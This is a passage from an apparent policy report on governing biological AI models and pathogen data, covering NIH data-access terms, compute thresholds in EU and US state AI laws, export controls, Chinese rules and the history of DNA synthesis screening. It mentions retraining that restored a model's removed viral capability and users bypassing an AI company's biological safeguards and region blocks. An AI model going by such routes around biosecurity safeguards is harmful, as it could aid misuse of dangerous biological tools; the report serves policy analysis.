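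The company may still have to obey other laws, such as the select agent rules if the virus is on the federal list. If it accepted even one small federal life-science grant, it would have to evaluate all its life-science research against the definitions and report any dangerous or borderline work. It might turn down the grant to avoid these requirements. A university scientist with a private backer could move a sensitive project into a separate company. Strict conditions might therefore make some of the riskiest work harder for the government to see. A company that hopes to sell vaccines to the government has more reason to follow the policy voluntarily.

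### What NIH requires of models trained on genetic data

NIH already applies detailed conditions to research volunteers' genetic and health records, which AI developers want. These conditions protect the volunteers' privacy, but a funder that wanted to restrict dangerous pathogen data would need much the same arrangements, including a rule for models trained on that data.

NIH keeps many of these records in the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). A scientist who wants them describes her project, and an official at her institution signs the application. A data access committee of federal staff checks that the project fits what the volunteers consented to. If the committee approves, she and her institution accept an agreement that limits how she may use the data and forbids her to pass them on. She usually has to report on the project and renew her access every year.

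NIH has tightened security for its controlled repositories. According to COGR, an association of research universities, applicants have had to attest since 25 January 2025 that their institution's computers meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive information outside government systems. COGR describes this standard as much stricter than NIH's earlier guidance. Developers who build tools for analysing the data must meet the same requirement. NIH has also barred institutions in countries of concern from the repositories.

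NIH introduced its rule on AI models in March 2025, in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025). Because a generative model may reveal parts of its training data, NIH treats the model and its weights as a "data derivative" subject to the same agreement as the records. Approved scientists can train models if NIH has agreed to that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it after the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project. They also may not paste the records into a public chatbot.

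In practice, this prevents scientists from openly releasing the weights of any generative model trained on the restricted records. It is one of the few existing rules that does so. It also applies to anyone who uses the data, so even a company with no federal grants has to accept NIH's terms to get access. A funder that controls a valuable dataset can therefore influence laboratories it doesn't fund.

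The same approach could work for the mutation table. If NIH paid for the experiment and required the laboratory to deposit the results in a controlled repository, both academic and commercial developers would have to agree not to release models trained on them. But the obligation to delete a model suits privacy better than biosecurity. Other scientists need the model to check the published results, and a vaccine team may need it for years. NIH treats the rule as temporary, and in May 2025 it asked for advice on preventing leaks while still encouraging innovation (*Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025).

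NIH's latest proposal would not cover pathogen data. Its draft policy on controlled data (NIH, 2025) lists the kinds of human data that scientists would have to protect, mostly taken from a binding Justice Department rule on sending Americans' data abroad. A repository would have to review each request, verify who is asking, restrict sharing with countries of concern and meet a recognised security standard. The simple registration in level 2 of NTI's framework would not meet these requirements.

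The draft does not apply to non-human data. NIH also proposed to remove non-human genomes from its older genomic data policy, which would leave them under its general data-sharing rules. A table of mutations that help a virus escape immunity would therefore have no protection under this policy, although human genomes would have detailed protection. The two other federal documents have similar gaps, because the draft biosafety policy covers laboratory work and the July 2026 policy doesn't prohibit model-building. NIH can set conditions for academic developers of biological AI models, who are not well covered by pledges and company agreements, but it has not yet done so.

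### What controlled access costs scientists

The drawbacks of controlled access are easier to document than its benefits. Learned, Durbin and colleagues (2019) described their experience at the Treehouse Childhood Cancer Initiative in California in *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*. Treehouse compares individual children's tumours with a large collection of other tumours, in the hope of finding treatments. Of the 11,485 samples in the collection, 11,239 came from public repositories.

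Straightforward applications took two to three months on average, and complicated ones up to six. Once the team had found the data it wanted, getting access and preparing the files took five to six months on average. In one case, the team waited a few months for permission to use a dataset that a study's author had recommended, then found that it held the wrong kind of data. The right data were in another, mislabeled dataset. Scientists usually cannot inspect restricted data before they apply, so they discover such mistakes only after the wait. Between June 2016 and August 2018, the team also spent about 350 hours processing more than 166 samples that proved too poor to use.

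Keeping the data in a secure facility caused other difficulties. When St. Jude Children's Research Hospital allowed the team to analyse nearly 900 samples on its cloud platform, early estimates of the cost exceeded $50,000. The team negotiated a lower price, but getting access took 12 months from the first request. A small laboratory might have given up, and vaccine researchers could do the same if a trusted research environment for pathogen data charged them the full cost of computing.

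These figures come from one team, and over half the datasets it used came from a European archive that NIH does not run. Universities' own lawyers or careless labelling caused some of the delays. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* surveyed genetic epidemiologists about dbGaP itself. Only 32% of those who had received data from it found the application easy, though 75% had the data within five months. The survey is more than a decade old and only 27% of those invited responded, but its results are broadly consistent with Treehouse's experience.

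It is less clear whether committees make consistent decisions. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a survey of committee members around the world, found that their committees follow different rules. Of these committees, 41% required unanimous agreement, 41% required a majority vote, and 15% left the final decision to the chair. An application that one member firmly opposed would fail under a unanimity rule but could pass by majority vote. The survey shows that inconsistent decisions are likely, but it did not measure how often they happen because it did not compare committees' decisions on the same application.

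Committee members also have little time for the work. In the survey, 17% of committees received more than 100 requests a month, and 71% of members said their job descriptions did not mention committee work. Reviewing pathogen data would add to this load and require people who understand virology, security and AI.

### Do scientists keep to the terms?

Once a committee has approved an application, NIH knows little about what happens to the data. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, obtained examples of confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Some scientists had done research outside their approved project, and some data had reached people without approval. NIH learned of the violations through progress reports, confessions and whistleblowers. GAO found that NIH had no comprehensive procedure for monitoring compliance and recommended that it create one.

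A recent case involved the ABCD Study, which follows the development of American children. According to the study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, a researcher gained access to the data by giving misleading information in his application. He then shared the data with someone who had no permission. NIH informed his institution, an investigation confirmed the misuse, and he lost access.

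The New York Times' *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (2026) brought the affair to wide attention and revealed that a researcher in China had obtained the ABCD Study's data in 2024 by faking an affiliation with an American university. The newspaper concluded that NIH relies heavily on "good-faith pledges". The study's *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth* disputes the impression that 16 papers on race and intelligence used its data. None did, although the researcher's associate later published results based on the data.

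NIH has since moved the data to a platform with stricter checks. According to the ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?*, users must complete training, work at an approved institution and have no record of misuse. These checks should stop some impostors, but not necessarily a qualified scientist who lies about her plans. Barring her afterwards does not recover any copies of the data. A single leak of a dataset useful for weapons could do lasting damage.

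A secure workspace makes copying harder, but someone still has to run it properly. NIH's All of Us programme, which keeps models and data inside such a workspace, pays an outside organisation to manage its data. *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, a report by the inspector general of NIH's parent department (HHS OIG), found that NIH had not ensured that this organisation limited users' access as the programme's rules required. NIH had also failed to tell the organisation about national security concerns over genetic data, which it needed to know to choose suitable protections.

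### Speed, reach and reversal

Funders can act faster than Congress and in much finer detail. NIH restricted the sharing of generative models two months before it asked the public for advice. It can name an exact security standard in an agreement and change it when technology changes. A legislature would struggle to write rules that specific and would be slow to correct them. Funders also already fund the academic laboratories that build many biological AI models, so they could add a condition on releasing weights to the next round of grants.

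The replacement for the 2024 policy took more than a year to appear, and in that time many scientists did not know what the rules would be. Between 2012 and 2026 the government issued five policies or sets of guidance on this kind of research, and a later administration could withdraw the present one just as easily. Universities now have to appoint officials, train every researcher each year and form committees for a system that may not last, so they have an incentive to do the minimum or to wait.

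Funders also have mixed motives when they supervise their own grantees. An agency wants the research it pays for to succeed, and a serious violation would embarrass both the agency and the university. The July 2026 policy partly addresses this by giving reviews to a separate body whose members must have no conflicts of interest. That body must report its recommendations publicly every year, but the funding agencies set it up and make the final decision. The independent board that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in 2026 would be further removed from the people who award grants.

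The policy's reach abroad is limited too. It bars federal money for life-science research in countries of concern and requires a risk assessment for sensitive projects in countries with weak oversight. This stops American taxpayers from paying for dangerous work there, but a foreign laboratory can continue the work if it finds another funder. It would then no longer have to follow American terms or report to an American agency, so cutting off a grant can end what little supervision there was.

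## What do binding laws already require of scientific AI models and data?

Unlike a grant condition, a statute can bind a laboratory regardless of who funds its work. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on powerful AI models, partly out of concern that the models could help with biological weapons. Yet none of these laws appears to cover Evo 2, one of the largest biological AI models released so far. The binding rules on scientific data mostly protect people's genetic privacy, and they do not cover pathogen data.

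The US Congress has not passed a law giving regulators broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. One Senate bill the service describes would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for making biological datasets ready for AI training. Another would promote AI research while guarding against the use of AI for chemical and biological threats.

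### Counting the calculations behind Evo 2

The AI laws rely heavily on compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an imperfect but practical proxy for what a model can do, because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that a developer can estimate before training starts.

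For many large language models, the guidelines give the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (the units of training data). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process corrects it.

The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, each of which is one token. Its training compute was therefore roughly

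6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This estimate is approximate because the formula is meant for a design called a dense transformer, and Evo 2's differs somewhat. But the true figure would have to be about 4.5 times the estimate to reach 10²⁵, the lower of the two main thresholds in force. The Commission expects developers' own estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

A developer can also estimate total computation from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) used this method for RoseTTAFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold. Eight chips running for 28 days at 62% of their peak speed gave at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Renting that computing power would have cost about $10,000 in 2023.

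| Threshold | Rule | Evo 2 (about 2.2 × 10²⁴) | RoseTTAFold (at most 3.7 × 10²⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 22 times above | 270 times below |
| 10²³, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | EU guideline for a general-purpose model | Above, but generates DNA | 270 times below |
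| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk | 4.5 times below | 27,000 times below |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York | 45 times below | 270,000 times below |

The laboratory with the mutation table would be even further from any threshold. Suppose it takes a published protein model with 650 million parameters and trains it further on 5,000 variants of a protein 1,000 amino acids long, for ten passes through the data. That is 50 million tokens and about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 500,000 times less than 10²³. The total would probably stay below the lowest threshold in the table even if it included the base model's original training. A run like this could produce a model that predicts which variants of a dangerous virus escape immunity.

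### Why the EU definition probably leaves Evo 2 out

Developers of any general-purpose model sold or offered in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Open-source developers can be exempt from some of the documentation requirements. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also notify the Commission, test for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if the model is open source. The AI Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

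These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

None of this applies unless a model is "general-purpose", which under the Act means that it shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2 easily exceeds the compute threshold but seems to fail the second criterion. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Evo 2 generates DNA sequences, which are text only in that they consist of characters, and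 users cannot ask it to plan an experiment. The Commission's guidelines also include an example of an out-of-scope model that was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, built specifically for modelling weather patterns or physical systems.

The answer is not quite certain, because the test is only indicative. In exceptional cases, a model that fails it can still be general enough to count as general-purpose. Evo 2 can score mutations in human genes and write bacterial genomes, and a biologist might fairly call those distinct tasks. The Act also lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk below the compute threshold, and the annex of criteria lists "biological sequences", such as DNA or proteins, as an example of a relevant type of input or output. But the Commission can use this power only on a general-purpose model, so a chatbot that also reads DNA is a likelier target than a model that only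 reads DNA.

NTI's *Risky Business*, an article on AI and bioterrorism, assumed that the EU's disclosure rules for generative AI covered biological design tools. The guidelines make that reading hard to defend, but they don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Its duties for general-purpose models apply only if the model is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include a free release. When the Commission set its 10²³ figure, it discounted smaller models that academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, because it thought them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. That may be sensible for chatbots, but academic and non-profit groups build many of the important models in biology.

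Even if Evo 2 counted as general-purpose, the rules would leave a gap for retraining. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, a threshold of about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Evo 2. Chan and colleagues report that the researchers who restored some of Evo 2's missing ability used data from 110 viruses that infect humans. If each genome were 30,000 letters long, about the length of a coronavirus genome, a thousand passes through all of them with the largest version of the model would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1/900 of that threshold.

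### Three state laws written for large companies

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It also covers incident reporting and whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to be similar to SB 53, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026.

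The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended text of the RAISE Act, defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model must be trained on a broad dataset, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The final act covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A successor to Evo 2 would need 45 times Evo 2's compute to reach the threshold, and its developers could still argue that a model that only generates DNA sequences isn't designed for general output.

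Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, respond to them and protect unreleased weights. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. Smaller developers of frontier models must only publish basic facts (such as the model's intended uses), report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A rich university could exceed the revenue threshold, but New York exempts universities engaged in academic research.

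| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main date | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Annual audits begin 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required every year for large developers |

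Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as the most significant difference between Illinois's law and those of the other two states. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law is otherwise generally similar to theirs. Unlike the auditors under the White House Accord, the Illinois auditors will check compliance with a law that the state's attorney general can enforce.

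The fines are small for companies of this size. For a first violation, a developer just over the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, and the largest companies would pay a much smaller share. New York had planned penalties ten times higher before it amended the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A public finding that a company misled people about biological risks might hurt it more than the fine.

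These laws do cover biological risks from chatbots and agents. New York counts a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. One example is a model giving expert-level help in creating a biological weapon. A developer must report a serious safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. California normally gives developers 15 days to report.

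Latham & Watkins notes that all three states exclude risks from information already public in substantially similar form, one of two exceptions that could matter a good deal in practice. No court has yet had to decide whether this exception covers a chatbot that merely finds and sorts published research. A company could claim that it does, and a regulator could reply that a sorted and corrected plan differs from facts scattered over 50 papers.

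The state laws also exclude harm involving a frontier model combined with other software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. Suppose a frontier model, acting as an agent, runs a biological AI model that designs something dangerous. The agent's developer might blame the biological model, which is too small for the law to cover. If the agent chose the tool, wrote the request and interpreted the result, its contribution looks material, but establishing that will depend on logs of what it did.

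### A lower threshold for biology, while it lasted

President Trump revoked the one American rule that would clearly have covered Evo 2 on 20 January 2025, about a month before the model came out. That rule, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to describe their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of safety tests, but they did not need permission to release anything.

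A report to the government would have told officials about Evo 2 early enough for them to ask for a test, though it would not have stopped anyone from downloading the model's weights. The order's compute threshold would still have been 270 times too high to cover RoseTTAFold. Moulange and colleagues concluded that compute is an impractical basis for governing most biological design tools, and NTI similarly objected that a narrow tool needs less computing power than a chatbot to become highly capable at its one job.

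Lowering the compute threshold further would cover more models, most of them harmless. A crop-protein model and a model of viral immune escape can use the same amount of compute, so a threshold low enough to include the second would also require paperwork for the first. Many of the developers filing that paperwork would be academic groups with no compliance staff.

### What a law could use instead of compute

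NTI recommends that policymakers look at the kind and amount of data a developer uses. This suits biology better, because a developer knows before training whether the dataset includes human viruses or measurements of how they spread. It also resembles the second trigger in the 2024 proposal by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, which would cover smaller models trained on especially sensitive data. But somebody has to write and update the list of sensitive data. A developer can also release a model trained on permitted data, and someone else can then add the excluded data, as happened with both Evo models. A data trigger would then have to bind anyone who retrains the model, even a student using a rented computer.

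Capability tests measure the danger directly. A regulator could, for example, require a licence or managed access only for models that predict the transmissibility of a virus above a set accuracy. Chan and colleagues favour testing before release, including tests of what a model can do after hostile retraining, but they list several weaknesses in the available tests. The questions may have been in the model's training data, and developers can tune a model to a test without changing its underlying ability. High scores on a computer may also be a poor guide to success in a laboratory, so Chan and colleagues want legal thresholds to take account of experimental evidence too. A company can absorb the cost of this testing, but a three-person academic group probably can't unless the government runs the tests.

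Moulange and colleagues point to the older American policies on dual-use research as another starting point. Those policies listed types of experiment, such as changing which hosts a pathogen can infect. A law could define a "biological design tool of concern" by similar functions, regardless of how the developer built it, so the definition would remain usable as hardware and architectures change. But a general model of DNA has no single function. Its developer could truthfully describe it as a tool for studying genomes, and a user could still apply it to any of the listed purposes.

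A regulator can also select models individually. The Commission, for example, can designate a model as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This would let it act on one model without regulating many harmless ones, but only if it learns about the model in time. If a university posts the weights on the day it publishes the paper, a designation three months later comes too late.

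These methods work better together. Training on certain types of data could trigger a short notice to a regulator, which takes a developer little effort, and the regulator could then test only the few models that look worrying. The EU procedure already works partly this way. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. It may not argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of a developer's continuing duties rather than grounds for exemption. Disallowing that argument would be sound for biological AI models too, since retraining can undo a safeguard.

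The laws also need a way to update their triggers. The Commission can adjust the EU thresholds itself through secondary legislation. In California, a state department can recommend new definitions, but the Legislature has to adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the attorney general rewrite the definitions directly.

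### A binding rule for human genetic data

The clearest example of mandatory control over a scientific dataset in the United States is a Justice Department rule that covers people's genomes. Since April 2025, it has restricted the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and to people and companies tied to them. The government fears that a foreign state could use such data for espionage, blackmail or military research. The rule applies to private companies and universities, whether or not they take public money.

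It covers data in "bulk", and the amount that counts as bulk depends on how sensitive the data are.

| Type of data | Counts as bulk above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other detailed molecular data, such as records of a person's proteins or RNA | 1,000 people |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Identifying details such as names linked to device numbers | 100,000 people |

The rule forbids an American company with the genomes of 150 patients from hiring a firm in Shanghai to analyse them. The company could hire the firm to analyse health records alone if it met federal security requirements, but no security measure is enough for bulk genetic data. The ban applies even if the company removes the patients' names, because the rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data. It also applies if the company sends 75 genomes in March and 75 in June, because transfers to the same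 recipient within 12 months count together. The company would risk a civil penalty of several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and anyone who wilfully broke the rule could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The Justice Department's rule can also apply to AI models. In one of the rule's examples, a company sells customers in a country of concern access to a chatbot that can reproduce the personal data in its training set. If the company knows or should know that the chatbot can do this, the rule treats it as if it had sold them the data. NIH takes a similar view of generative models in its terms for genetic data, but those terms bind only people who want NIH's data.

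The rule exempts research under federal grants and some clinical trials and drug approvals, so it restricts private work the most. NIH separately bans access from countries of concern, which covers some of the grant-funded research that the rule exempts.

The rule doesn't protect the mutation table, because its definition of human molecular data excludes pathogen-specific data, even when the pathogen's sequences are mixed in with a patient's own. An American laboratory could therefore be prosecuted for sending 101 people's genomes to Beijing but face no penalty under this rule for sending a table of the mutations that help a virus escape those people's antibodies. The exclusion is deliberate, since the Justice Department wrote the rule to protect Americans' data. Still, the rule shows that a government can set numerical limits on a dataset, add up transfers over time and bind private companies,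 all of which people sometimes call impractical for biology.

### Export controls and published weights

Export controls are an older kind of binding rule. American companies need a licence to send certain sensitive goods, software and technical information abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The controls cover dangerous pathogens and some of the know-how for producing them.

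Model weights are digital files, so the same export controls could cover them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the weights were openly available. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The rule would not have applied to Evo 2, because its weights are public and its training used far less compute than the threshold.

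Even without such a rule, publication usually takes information outside Commerce's controls. Moulange and colleagues describe exemptions for published material and for fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share. Commerce's regulations treat software posted publicly online as published, apart from certain encryption and firearms software. When Moulange and colleagues wrote in 2023, the State Department, which controls military items, had no equivalent exemption for internet posting, and they found it unclear how these overlapping rules applied to biological design tools.

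The exemptions are reasonable, because scientists could hardly work if they needed a licence for every conference talk, and a licence would do little to contain information that anyone can already read. But for model weights, the exemption favours unrestricted release, which is the least reversible choice. Software counts as published only if people can pass it on without restriction. A developer who follows NTI's framework and forbids users to share a high-risk model has therefore not published it. She may have to check whether export rules apply before giving it to a colleague in another country, while a developer who posts the same model for everyone may not. In most cases she would need no licence, but she would have to pay a lawyer to confirm that.

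A government could close this gap by requiring a licence for a narrow class of biological AI models, even when a developer wants to publish them, much as the US Commerce Department did for some encryption software. In the United States, a developer would probably challenge the requirement as a restriction on free speech.

### China's laws and ethics committees

China has no single AI law, and several sets of rules each only partly cover biological AI models. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations established in China may do high- and medium-risk work, and they must get approval or register it. Banned research can bring fines of 1 million to 10 million yuan (roughly $140,000 to $1.4 million), or more if the work was very profitable. The law's definition of biotechnology research includes efforts to understand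 organisms as well as to change them, so officials could plausibly apply it to model-building. The July 2026 American policy, by contrast, generally doesn't prohibit purely computational work.

Chinese measures in force since December 2023 also require universities, hospitals and companies to set up an ethics committee if their research in the life sciences or AI touches on sensitive ethical questions. Outside experts must review the committee's decisions on a published list of high-risk projects, which includes making new species that could seriously affect human health or the environment. Building an organism from an AI model's design could fall into that category, though training the model would not obviously do so. As with American biosafety committees, the researchers' own institution does much of the checking, but the Chinese requirement applies regardless of who funds the research.

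China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly govern services offered to the public and exempt institutions that develop models without offering them publicly. They were written mostly for text, images, audio and video. The provider of a public chatbot that answers biology questions has to comply, but a research institute using a protein model internally does not.

China, like the United States, regulates human genetic data more strictly. Foreign organisations may not collect Chinese genetic samples in China or send them abroad, and Chinese institutions need approval or registration for many joint projects. Officials must carry out a security review before anyone gives foreigners access to the genome sequences of more than 500 people. The two governments set different thresholds but take much the same approach, and each worries mainly about the other having its citizens' genomes. Neither government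 designed its genetic data rules to stop people from training a dangerous model on pathogen data.

### Rules that stop at the border

Of these laws, the EU's has the widest reach. A company anywhere in the world that offers a general-purpose model on the European market must comply and, with some exceptions for open-source models, appoint a representative in the EU. Companies that want European customers have a reason to comply, but a university group outside the EU that posts a biological AI model online has no European sales to lose.

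Moulange and colleagues expected this to be a bigger problem in biology than in general-purpose AI. Most of the leading chatbot developers were in the United States, where one government could regulate them, but academic laboratories and start-ups build biological tools all over the world. If a few countries set no rules, a developer could move to one of them, or more likely would already be based there.

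RAND (2026) reached a similar conclusion in August in its report *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which proposes nine safeguards and finds that several become less effective if the United States acts alone. Three of the safeguards would restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, partly through protections for open-source models and managed access to sensitive systems. One would widen the screening of customers and products for materials that could be used in a biological weapon. Three would deter attacks through early warning, tracing an attack to its source and responding quickly to outbreaks. Two would monitor how people use AI models and share warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

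The restrictions on tools look the most vulnerable to a country that doesn't take part, because one equivalent model posted abroad would undo much of their value. Fast vaccine production would still protect Americans whatever other governments do. According to RAND, cutting off materials and information may be enough to stop a lone person with little training, while a state programme can work around such barriers and may be more easily deterred by the chance of being caught. The detection systems RAND wants for this purpose need infrastructure that no single company, agency or country can build alone, and some of the safeguards will take years to put in place.

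Even a company that controls its own servers has trouble blocking users by region. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some users had bypassed its biological safeguards, including blocks on access from certain regions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. They may have wanted a better research tool than they could get at home. A law requiring every American company to block the same regions would face the same evasion, though a company that detected it could close the accounts.

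## What does DNA synthesis screening show about moving from voluntary to mandatory?

Suppliers have to make and ship synthetic DNA before anyone can use it, so they have a chance to stop a dangerous order. A model developer has no such chance once the weights are public. Suppliers began screening orders voluntarily about twenty years ago. The US government later told scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, and Congress is now considering bills that would require every supplier to do so. Researchers can therefore compare the same safeguard as a voluntary practice, a condition of funding, and a legal requirement, although in the United States the legal requirement is still only a proposal.

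### How a supplier checks an order

Scientists usually order DNA by uploading the sequence they want to a supplier's website. The supplier's software compares it with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and a worrying match is called a "sequence of concern". After a match, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, according to *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* by Gammack, who heads a company that screens its own orders.

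Under the 2024 federal framework, suppliers were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) in an order, according to a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). An order of 1,000 letters contains 801 overlapping stretches, so software has to check them. Checking shorter stretches can reveal smaller pieces of a dangerous gene, but it also causes more false alarms, because harmless and harmful organisms share many short sequences. Suppliers did not have to verify the customer if a match posed no known risk of disease or poisoning.

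Most of the expense comes from the matches that remain. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, explained in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that suppliers can automate most of the process, but anything close to a match takes up a highly paid employee's time. That employee has to work out what the sequence is and whether the customer may have it. The DNA may also pass through several hands. Federal guidance, as ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes it, asks suppliers and resellers to verify everyone who receives a sequence of concern, and asks all parties to keep records of each transfer. (ASPR is the preparedness office of the US health department, HHS.)

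If the laboratory with the mutation table orders the gene for its virus's surface protein, the software correctly flags the order. The supplier recognises the university, finds the lead scientist's papers and perhaps asks the biosafety officer to confirm the project. The gene then arrives a few days late. The young vaccine company in Nairobi would probably wait longer for the same gene, because the supplier would have less evidence to check.

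### From mail-order poliovirus to a federal framework

In 2002, American researchers reported that they had built infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history of screening with this experiment. Private groups took the first steps to prevent misuse, and by the mid-2000s they had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

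Many suppliers had no such checks. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered part of the smallpox genome through the mail, which exposed the risks of an unregulated industry, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. That same year, the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the government issue screening guidelines, according to JCVI, a genomics research institute.

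*Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, made a reasonable case for going no further than guidelines. It argued that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to update as technology changes. It favoured "soft" governance, in which suppliers follow voluntary standards and government policies encourage them to do so.

For a few years the voluntary approach worked much as its supporters hoped. In 2009, a group of leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. The US government posted draft guidance that November, took comments for 60 days and received 22 individual responses. HHS published the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, in October 2010. According to Gammack, the consortium's protocol is based on federal guidance.

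The next federal guidance came 13 years later, so a voluntary standard can go out of date as easily as a regulation. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which was also voluntary, covered RNA as well as DNA and advised customers and resellers as well as manufacturers. It recommended that manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, verify buyers and have the machines check sequences before making them.

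In April 2024 the White House science office, OSTP, made screening a funding condition through its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), issued under President Biden's executive order on AI. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal life-science research funding were to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed the framework. This put the duty on grant recipients, who already had contracts with the government, rather than on suppliers, whom the government had no law to compel.

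Suppliers attested to their own compliance. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, for example, is the company's statement to its customers. A university could keep such a statement on file but had little means of checking whether the supplier's screening software worked.

The framework's final stage, a stricter standard due on 13 October 2026, would have reduced the 200-letter stretches to 50 and covered more kinds of dangerous sequence. In May 2025, however, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the whole framework. On 2 October 2026, Ram warned suppliers in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the new standard would apply in eleven days and that the promised guidance on how to meet it had not appeared. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, by contrast, described the framework as already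 scrapped by the administration. A supplier could reasonably have been unsure whether to pay for new software.

A year earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had warned of this problem in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), arguing that "policy whiplash" between administrations could undermine suppliers' market incentives to invest in screening. ARI wanted Congress to put the requirement into law, along with a process for updating the technical standards without new legislation.

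### What changed in November 2026

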